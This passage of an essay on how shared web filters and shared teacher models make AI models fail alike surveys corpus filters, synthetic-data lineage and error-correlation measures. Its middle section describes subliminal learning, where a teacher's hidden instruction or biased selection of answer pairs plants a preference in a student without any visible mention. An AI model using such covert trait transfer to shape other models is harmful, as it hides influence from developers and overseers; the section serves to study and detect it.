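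Combining classifiers keeps pages that a single classifier would miss. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that models trained on the full corpus match those trained on DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, and that the corpus has four times as much distinct text from real web pages. Nemotron-CC also contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens.

Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers against its own language-model judge of quality. It measured how often each classifier scored a page the judge would keep above one it would discard, so guessing would give 50%. DCLM's classifier agreed with the judge 59.5% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 66.4%. Reflection's own classifier reached 94.9%, which isn't surprising because Reflection had trained it on the same judge's labels. In a fairer comparison, models trained on English text ranked by Reflection's classifier reached the same performance with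 about a quarter less computing power than models using DCLM's ranking. Two of the most widely copied classifiers are therefore probably far from the best available.

### How recipes spread

A filter spreads most simply when developers download text it has already selected. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), the report on a family of small models, lists Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu among its data sources. The developers kept each source's existing filters and trained no quality classifier of their own. They later selected documents by their estimated effect on the skills they wanted, but they could choose only from pages that the earlier filters had kept.

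Other teams copy the processing steps of existing datasets so that they can compare results. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a corpus made from 12 years of Common Crawl, followed DCLM's and FineWeb's early processing steps "to ensure comparability with established baselines". But any mistake in the copied steps will also affect the new corpus.

Filtering recipes are also reused across languages. For a Turkish model, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) took the Turkish part of FineWeb2, added newer crawls, and applied rules in the style of Gopher and C4 along with a Turkish check for clutter. To find near-copies, it used 14 groups of eight numbers, the same settings that Alrashed and Orabona used for Arabic. Reusing those settings is probably harmless, but rules about word length or common words are riskier to copy because Turkish builds long words from many parts and has no equivalent of "the".

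Teams competing to clean Common Crawl best have produced some real differences in their filters, such as Reflection's recent use of separate rules for technical pages. But copying a free, tested set of rules takes less work than writing new ones, so a small team has little reason to write its own.

### Everyday language and useful facts

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's banned-word list removed a large share of text in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 12 open corpora and to newer filters. They call the variety African American Language and identified it with the same dialect model that Dodge and colleagues used.

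The model labeled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2 as African American Language, compared with 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Since FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, the educational classifier accounts for the roughly thirtyfold drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of documents labeled as African American Language and as the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American Language documents lower scores. But the labels are unreliable, which weakens this result. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the documents the dialect model was most confident about. Many of the wrongly labeled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter ought to remove. The filters probably do discard real African American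 Language more often, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much.

A fairer filter might not add much natural speech, because few transcripts of real conversations are online. Most of the 16 filters scored such transcripts higher than song lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

Filters also remove useful factual pages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model with 80 billion parameters, looked for such pages among the top five results of web searches and checked whether each was in the model's training data. It found that 35% were, 24% had been in the raw corpus but were filtered out, and 41% had never been in the corpus. The filters therefore removed about two in five of the useful pages that had been collected.

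They traced part of the loss to a small classifier. When they added pages that it had rejected but a classifier 16 times larger had accepted, test scores improved more consistently than with any other change. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time, so they first used faster filters to remove the obvious junk. This kept about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the computation.

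### Test questions that pass the filter

Filtering makes some material more common. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* summarizes the finding of *Gaperon*, a report by Nathan Godey and colleagues on a set of English-French models, as "neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination". This is probably because test questions with worked answers look like excellent teaching material.

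Suppose one page in 100,000 contains test questions, and a filter keeps 60% of those pages but only 10% of the rest. The filtered corpus will then have about six such pages in 100,000. If this raises a model's scores, the developers may credit the filter with improving the text, and other teams will copy it because of the higher scores. Developers should therefore search for test questions in the filtered text, even if they have already searched the raw crawl.

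### Training without a filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a Stanford paper, tests whether large models need quality filters at all. It compares an unfiltered 670-million-token sample with the five filtered versions in the table above. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on the same text for as many passes as were useful. The paper then measures how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus.

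For the smallest model, the unfiltered text looked unlikely to catch up with most of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The DCLM version may have lost because it had too little text, since 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and the unfiltered sample still won.

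The researchers also added junk to the training data on purpose. Documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model once it had trained long enough. The exception was a mix with eight times as much junk as real text, but that model was still improving when training ended. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Strings of random letters helped less, but the harm they did shrank as models grew. The researchers think a large model has room to learn the junk separately from everything else, while in a small model the two compete for space. They proved this for a much simpler kind of model.

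A model will presumably learn a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Copenhagen, if it reads it often enough. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model sort them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. This result is reassuring for exam subjects, but the researchers did not test topics on which false claims are popular.

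The researchers repeated the comparison with larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens, this time comparing unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. A 1-billion-parameter model did better with unfiltered text after about one pass through the smallest sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens, and ten with 10 billion. They fitted two curves to such results, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both curves estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for the full 240-trillion-token pool.

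The crossover, at 10³⁰ operations, is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that the researchers give for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so reaching the crossover would take roughly 300,000 times as much compute. At 600 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would train a model with some 17 trillion parameters and make about 40 passes through the pool. The researchers also had to extrapolate from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

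At today's budgets, quality filters still save a great deal of computing power, and a team with a few thousand dollars should use one. But the result suggests that filters should become looser as models grow. Reflection found the same pattern when it divided its English web text into 20 levels of quality. Its smallest test models did best on the top three levels, and its largest did best on the top six. It kept nine for Beam itself. Teams can also sample good text more often instead of deleting the rest. Held describes how Marin sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then used just over 1,000 small training runs to estimate how often to draw from each group.

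The no-filter result also concerns only how well models predict ordinary text. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out dangerous biology so that models would not learn it, and having more computing power is no reason to put it back. Filters also happen to remove most planted comments. If every developer trained on the whole pool, filters would no longer be a common cause of failure, but all the developers would be using the same web text.

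### Atlantic-CC

For Atlantic-CC, Liang had a language model follow a written description to clean up or discard raw web pages. The model replaces the extraction software, the inherited rules and the classifier.

The method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same Common Crawl pages. Liang trained models of up to 2.9 billion parameters on each dataset and compared them by bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The new text lowered bits per byte by up to 12.9%. Using the chain of small models that imitates the language model lowered it by a further 5.3% to 9.1% at the two larger sizes.

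The significance of the 94.6% agreement between Liang's small models and the large one depends on how much the large model discards. If it rejects nine pages in ten, a program that rejected everything would agree with it 90% of the time. Anyone planning to reuse the small models should check how many pages they reject that the large model keeps, particularly in rare subjects.

The Atlantic-CC method could make corpora less alike. A developer can read the description, disagree with a sentence and replace it, which is much easier than working out what a classifier has learned from 200,000 examples. Two teams with different descriptions and different language models could select quite different text. The finished corpus, however, is more likely to make developers dependent on the same data. It is large enough to train a model on its own, so many developers will probably download it rather than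 pay to write a description and curate their own corpus.

### Comparing two filters on one sample

A developer considering a second corpus can test, with fairly little work, whether its filter keeps the kinds of pages that the first corpus's filter removes. The test needs a random sample of pages that neither filter has been applied to. A sample of FineWeb won't work, because its pages have already passed FineWeb's rules. The developer should extract the text once, remove duplicates, run both filters at their published settings, and sort the pages by kind. A language model can do the sorting if a person checks some of its labels.

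The numbers below are invented to show how to read the result for 10,000 pages.

| Kind of page | Both keep | Only A discards | Only B discards | Both discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and keyword lists | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3,880 |
| Shops and companies | 100 | 200 | 150 | 2,550 |
| News and articles | 250 | 200 | 150 | 400 |
| Forums and personal writing | 50 | 75 | 400 | 975 |
| Technical reference | 100 | 200 | 40 | 160 |

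About 80% of the sampled pages fail both filters. This is only slightly more than the 76% expected by chance if the filters were unrelated, since each discards about 87%. The rows for individual page types are more useful. Filter A discards 360 technical pages and filter B keeps 200 of them, so a developer who uses A would recover more than half of the lost technical pages by adding a corpus made with B. Filter A also discards 1,050 forum pages, but B keeps only 75 of those, so adding the same corpus would recover few of them.

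Someone should then read a few hundred of the pages that both filters discard, excluding obvious spam. If 60 of 300 turn out to be useful, the true share of useful pages is probably between 15% and 25%, and the developer would have to get that text from outside the two corpora.

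## Tracing shared teacher models

Two corpora with no pages in common can still have the same faults if the same model helped make them. Developers now use teacher models at almost every stage of training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that models write synthetic text, filter pretraining corpora, label preferences and judge outputs.

### How a teacher gets into the data

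In the most direct case, a developer collects prompts, records a teacher's answers, and trains a student model to produce the same text.

A teacher model can also rewrite web pages. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports on a German-first model meant to run on phones. Its developers took 84 billion tokens of text with low scores for educational value and had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rewrite it as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the resulting 73 billion tokens did about as well as models trained on text that had originally scored higher. The new text was shorter, probably because the rewriting removed repetition and colloquial language, so rewriting can narrow a corpus's style much as a filter does.

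When a teacher rates documents for a filter, the student may never train on anything the teacher wrote, but the ratings determine which pages it trains on. A teacher can also influence a filter indirectly. DCLM-Baseline's classifier was trained partly on OpenHermes, a synthetic dataset, so the models that generated OpenHermes helped determine which human-written web pages the corpus includes.

In reinforcement learning, a judge model, rather than a program, can score or compare the student's answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a judge called Qwen-3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, whose name suggests that NVIDIA built it from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

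Suppose one team has a teacher model answer 100,000 medical questions in English, and another has the same model rewrite German health websites. The two corpora share no documents, so a search for shared URLs or near-copies would find nothing. But if the teacher has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, both corpora may contain the error. The error is more likely in the answers, since a rewritten page should keep the dose from the original.

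### The teachers of one open model

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) names most of the models that helped train Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters.

| Stage or type of data | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nemotron 3 Super | Supplied the initial weights |
| Distillation on 1 trillion tokens | Nemotron 3 Ultra Base | Supplied next-token probabilities to imitate |
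| Indian-language pretraining | Gemma 4 31B | Translated English documents and scored the translations |
| Mathematics and science | Kimi K3 | Wrote worked solutions |
| Mathematical proofs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Wrote proofs |
| Competitive programming | GLM-5.2 | Wrote solutions |
| Chat | Recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models | Wrote replies |
| Images and video | Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | Helped create questions, reasoning and examples of tool use |
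| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Judged mathematics and science answers |
| Reinforcement learning for chat | A variant of Nemotron 3 Ultra's judge, and Gemma 4 31B | Judged replies against Gemma's |
| Final distillation | Specialized versions of the model itself | Scored the student's text token by token |

(In distillation, a student learns to imitate a teacher. Here it matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than finished text.)

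The outside teachers come from Google and four Chinese companies, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The list has at least one gap. Recordings of AI agents at work made up a tenth of a 65-billion-token stage of software training, and NVIDIA refers readers to a separate paper for how it built them.

A developer can change the teacher model while keeping the same prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the main reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept the same problem sets but had Kimi K3 write new answers to the mathematics and science questions. Comparing only the prompts would make the two models' reasoning data look almost identical.

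The lineage also continues into other developers' models. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a model that started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B base and was trained on about 14 million examples from NVIDIA's public post-training data for Nemotron 3 Nano. That model then served as a teacher. Its students may inherit something from the models that wrote NVIDIA's examples, though a list of the students' direct teachers would not include those models.

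NVIDIA's Indian-language data could become an important source of shared errors across models. The company generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages, used fewer than 10 billion of them for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and plans to release the whole collection. For the 12 main languages, Gemma 4 both translated the documents and filtered the translations for quality. NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may favor its own translations, and people reviewed only a sample. At NVIDIA's improved speed of 0.335 GPU-hours per million English tokens, translating the 1.36 trillion input tokens for these languages into their native scripts would take about 455,000 GPU-hours, not counting quality checks. Most teams working on Odia or Nepali will therefore probably download the collection instead of making their own, along with any mistakes that Gemma makes consistently in those languages.

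### Why post-training depends on teachers

Post-training has no shared stock of tasks comparable to the web's documents. Hall explains that one is hard to build because each reinforcement learning task needs an environment, a goal, tools, and a grader that checks the result. The environment must also reset to exactly the same state so that a model can try again.

Software comes closest to meeting these conditions, since programmers keep old versions of their code, write down what needs fixing, and write automatic tests. Even so, few records are usable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, drew on just over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 had the necessary issue and tests, and only 2,294, or about 2.5% of the total, became tasks that would run. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as flawed. An audit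 of the 500 tasks that OpenAI approved found that about a sixth were also faulty.

Most other kinds of work leave even less complete records, so developers use models to create tasks. For a finance assistant, NVIDIA had a teacher model write questions about companies' official filings, checked the questions by a vote among several runs, and had teacher models solve them again to produce training examples. Voting among runs of one model catches occasional mistakes but not ones the model makes every time.

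Some tasks depend less on a teacher's judgment. NVIDIA's programming exercises include 2,847 problems from past competitions, and software runs each answer against a set of tests. A wrong solution from the teacher would fail these tests unless they were faulty. Chat and advice have no equivalent tests, so the choice of judge matters most there.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

It is no surprise that a student copies mistakes it can see in a teacher's answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits that the training data never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

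1. Give a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as "You love owls."
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Train a student on the numbers, starting from the same base model as the teacher but without the hidden instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a Qwen model.

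How strongly a student picks up a teacher's hidden trait depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats. When training could change all of a student's weights, it named cats 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small add-on, it named cats 87% of the time. More distinct examples also strengthened the effect, and full training needed orders of magnitude more of them than training a small add-on did. A developer therefore can't assume that training only a small add-on, or using a large dataset, will prevent hidden traits from passing on.

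Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting model. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the same direction the teacher's moved. They found no transfer between models with different starting points.

Hidden preferences can also pass through ordinary text, and even through a selection of text that the teacher didn't write. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, a developer starts with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The teacher scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction *s* shifts its probabilities toward the preferred answer *a* over the rejected answer *b*:

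*w* = ln [P(*a* | *s*) / P(*b* | *s*)] − ln [P(*a*) / P(*b*)]

Suppose the teacher assigns *a* twice the probability of *b* without the instruction and ten times the probability with it. Then *w* = ln 10 − ln 2, or about 1.6. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the preference in the instruction, even if no pair mentions it. A biased filter or judge can therefore pass on its bias even when it selects from clean text. However, the experiments used deliberately biased selection, so they don't measure how much bias an ordinary filter passes on.

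### Transfer between model families

Several later experiments support Cloud and colleagues' condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student trained on its number sequences, or from a Qwen teacher to an OLMo student. Qwen, for instance, named dogs 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo and 5.2% of the time afterward.

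*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a useful skill instead of a preference. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters until it was right 97.6% of the time, then had it answer unrelated questions. A second copy of the original model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far less accurate than its teacher. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training on the answers and 9.5% after, though direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

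Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more than any control did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability among those students.

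| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
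| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest Pythia results across models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the preference and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%.

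Traits passed between different models more easily when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its text. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities can include "bear" as a likely next token even where the text never uses the word, so the signal was less hidden than in the number experiments. In a related test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one when the researchers left animal names out of the training signal. NVIDIA used teachers' next-token probabilities to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, so text filters alone would not screen everything its teachers pass on.

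Models have also picked up preferences from the ordinary answers of a teacher in a different model family, even after filters removed obvious references to those preferences. But Feng and colleagues report that people and judge models could often spot remaining traces of the preference in those answers. For models from different families, the greater risk is probably copying the same visible errors, because that doesn't require a shared starting point. Hidden transfer matters more when developers build many models on one popular base and use a version of that base as the teacher.

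### What similar answers can reveal

When developers don't name their teacher models, outsiders can look for signs of them in the models' answers. Mansour and Heckel gave seven chat models the prompts from OpenHermes and trained a small classifier on 10,000 answers from each. It could tell most pairs apart fairly well, but for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 it was wrong 48.7% of the time, about as bad as guessing. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time.

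The two models were much easier to tell apart on prompts from Alpaca and UltraChat, two other instruction datasets. Mansour and Heckel therefore suggest that DeepSeek-V3's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could have this effect, they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The larger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%.

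This makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Both models could have learned from a third model's answers, or DeepSeek could have learned from GPT-4o text on the web. A classifier also can't show which model influenced the other, how much of the training data was involved, or whether the two get the same questions wrong.

In the Qwen test, the classifier could tell Qwen's answers from GPT-4o's about four times in five, even though Qwen had definitely learned from GPT-4o. Distinguishable answers are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, and a developer can't conclude from them that the models had different teachers.

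### Using several teachers

If one teacher is a common cause of failure, an obvious remedy is to use several. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 19 teachers for general instructions and 15 for mathematics. It sends each prompt to the teacher whose answer is likely to help a particular student most, weighing the quality of the answer against how easily the student can learn from it.

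Using many teachers raised the average scores of five small student models on six tests by 2.7 to 5.6 points over using the strongest single teacher. But choosing one suitable teacher for each student alone raised scores by 1.6 to 4.3 points. For four of the five students, most of the gain came from choosing a more suitable teacher, and using many teachers added less than two points.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the student models performed but not whether they made different mistakes. The 19 teacher models they used for general instructions came from only four companies. A single reward model rated the quality of the answers, so a fault in it could have affected the whole dataset.

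The teachers may also resemble each other, because they trained on the same web pages or on each other's answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that models from different developers often give similar answers to open-ended questions. Suppose ten teachers each answer a tenth of the prompts on some subject. If one teacher has a fact wrong, the student sees nine correct answers for every incorrect one. If six of the ten learned the same error from one source, most of the answers about that fact will be wrong.

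Using several teachers doesn't guarantee that they are independent, as Nemotron 3.5 Super's last training stage shows. NVIDIA calls this stage "multi-teacher" distillation and had also used the method for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The teachers specialize in areas such as reasoning, chat and video, but all of them began as the same partly trained model that became the student. They help combine skills, but any fault in that earlier model may be in all of them.

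Advice on choosing teachers may also lead developers to the same few models. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, trained 240 students on data from ten teachers in six languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest average score, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B came ninth, and the best teachers were broadly the same for students from different families. When nobody knows which teacher is best, the paper recommends one from the student's own family. Following this advice is sensible for a single developer, but if many choose Gemma, its mistakes will spread further. Hidden traits also pass on most strongly when the teacher is built on the student's own base model.

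Researchers need to test directly whether students fail more independently when they learn from several teachers instead of one. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) would be a good starting point. It divided 13,500 questions into four parts and had a different model answer each part, then built comparison sets in which one model answered every question. Researchers could train several students on each kind of data and compare which questions they get wrong. However, if every student learns from the same four teachers, the students may still get the same questions wrong.

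### A record for synthetic data

No one seems to have published a count of which teachers produced today's popular synthetic datasets. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some examples, such as Baize, which contains conversations generated with ChatGPT, and the Magpie collections, which include series named after Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Gemma. But examples can't show what share of training data comes from each teacher.

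A count would be possible if every synthetic dataset came with a short record of its origins. The example below uses the Hindi part of NVIDIA's Indian-language data.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Teacher and exact version | Gemma-4-31B-it |
| What the teacher did | Translated whole documents from English |
| Source of the prompts or documents | English documents under 4,096 tokens, mostly from Nemotron-CC |
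| Filter or judge | The same Gemma model, which had to give a translation at least 75 out of 100; it rewrote and rechecked the rest |
| Amount of text produced | 149.3 billion tokens in Hindi script and 18.4 billion in Roman letters |
| Share of the tokens used in training | Part of the 10% of a 100-billion-token stage that NVIDIA set aside for Indian-language text |

The exact version matters because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. The record should also include any hidden instructions, because they were the only difference between Cloud and colleagues' owl-preferring teacher and the ordinary model. If the teacher learned from other models, the record should link to those models' records.

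Developers should report what share of the training data came from each teacher at each stage of training. A few billion tokens are a tiny part of pretraining but may be most of post-training, where they can have a large effect on how the model answers. A hospital choosing a second model to check its first could then compare the two models' training records and avoid a pair that learned medical answers from the same teacher.

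## Measuring whether models fail together

Training records can show that two models used the same corpus or teacher, but not whether the models get the same questions wrong. Finding that out takes a test, and the result depends heavily on how the analyst sets it up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the models and the test items.
2. Decide what counts as the same failure. Both models being wrong is a loose definition, and both giving the same wrong answer is a stricter one.
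3. Choose a null model, the baseline that says how often independent models would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on correctness 82% of the time by chance.
4. Subtract the baseline from the observed agreement to get the excess.
5. Repeat the calculation with another null model. If the excess disappears, it depended on the choice of baseline.

The analyst should also check the answer key, because a wrong key makes good models appear to fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of these cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, though, and the key was usually right even when every model missed the question.

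### Counting identical wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong. The answers come from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
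|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. On HELM, the fitted results imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the rate is 74%. Being from the same company raises the rate by only about two percentage points.

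The measure can also reveal unexpected links between models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, but such close agreement is hard to explain unless they share some component.

The 60% average is weaker evidence, because the baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts three quarters of wrong answers while the others attract an eighth each. Two independent models that both err will then agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time. Tempting options could therefore produce the whole HELM figure. They may well account for much of the agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option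 87% of the time on average. But an option may be tempting because the models were all trained on the same misleading text, so this explanation doesn't rule out a shared flaw.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. If two models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on a share

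*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

of the questions. If the observed share is *c*_obs, then

error consistency = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models are always right or wrong together. Two models that are each 80% accurate have a *c*_exp of 0.68, so if they agree on 84% of questions, they score 0.5.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the same final formula but changes both parts:

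- *c*_obs is the average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*), where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities the two models give to option *o*. This is how often they would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.
- *c*_exp is *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × *r*. Here *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and *r* is the average chance that two random wrong answers match, or 1/3 with four options.

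If both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.72 would give a CAPA of about 0.19.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks, and more steeply for models trained to follow instructions than for base models. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, but the studies are not fully independent, since both used answers from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both also cover models now well behind the leading ones.

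### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no correct answer, so researchers compare the responses themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used software to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o reached 81% similarity and used some identical phrases when describing a phone case. Mansour and Heckel also found these two models' answers hard to tell apart.

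It's harder to say how much similarity is too much. Randomly paired responses scored between 10% and 20%, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not a matched baseline, because those pairs can answer different requests, while any two answers to the same request, such as descriptions of a phone case, will have something in common. A better baseline is the similarity between different people's answers to the same request. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. This is good evidence that models give similar answers, but it doesn't show that they fail together, because a shared answer, such as calling time a river, isn't necessarily an error.

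### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but excluding 154 questions suspected of this only changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78.

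Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster. The correlations don't establish this, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two programs pick a random probability between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions resolve yes. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the programs' errors is

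(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

even though their forecasts have nothing to do with each other. Real forecasts contain information, so this is only a rough comparison, but a correlation of 0.75 clearly doesn't require a shared flaw. Conventional epidemic models can score even higher. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found error correlations often above 0.95 within clusters of COVID-19 forecasting models.

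A simple fix is to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. The two random programs would then score zero, as they would on the measure in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which correlates squared errors. Spiro's data do contain one shared error that doesn't depend on the correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias.

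*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared newer models' forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 differed more and was about as accurate. The researchers then found the best combination of five forecasts and measured how the score changed when they excluded each model. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The test set is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but excluding each model shows whether it adds anything useful, which similarity alone can't show.

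The best evidence of shared numerical errors comes from questions that ask models for rough estimates of quantities. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models. All the models guessed too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. After that trend was removed, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. Removing the trend also removes most of the problem in Spiro's calculation, because it accounts for the true value that both errors contain. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, too few to be the main explanation for the correlation.

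### Allowing for difficult questions

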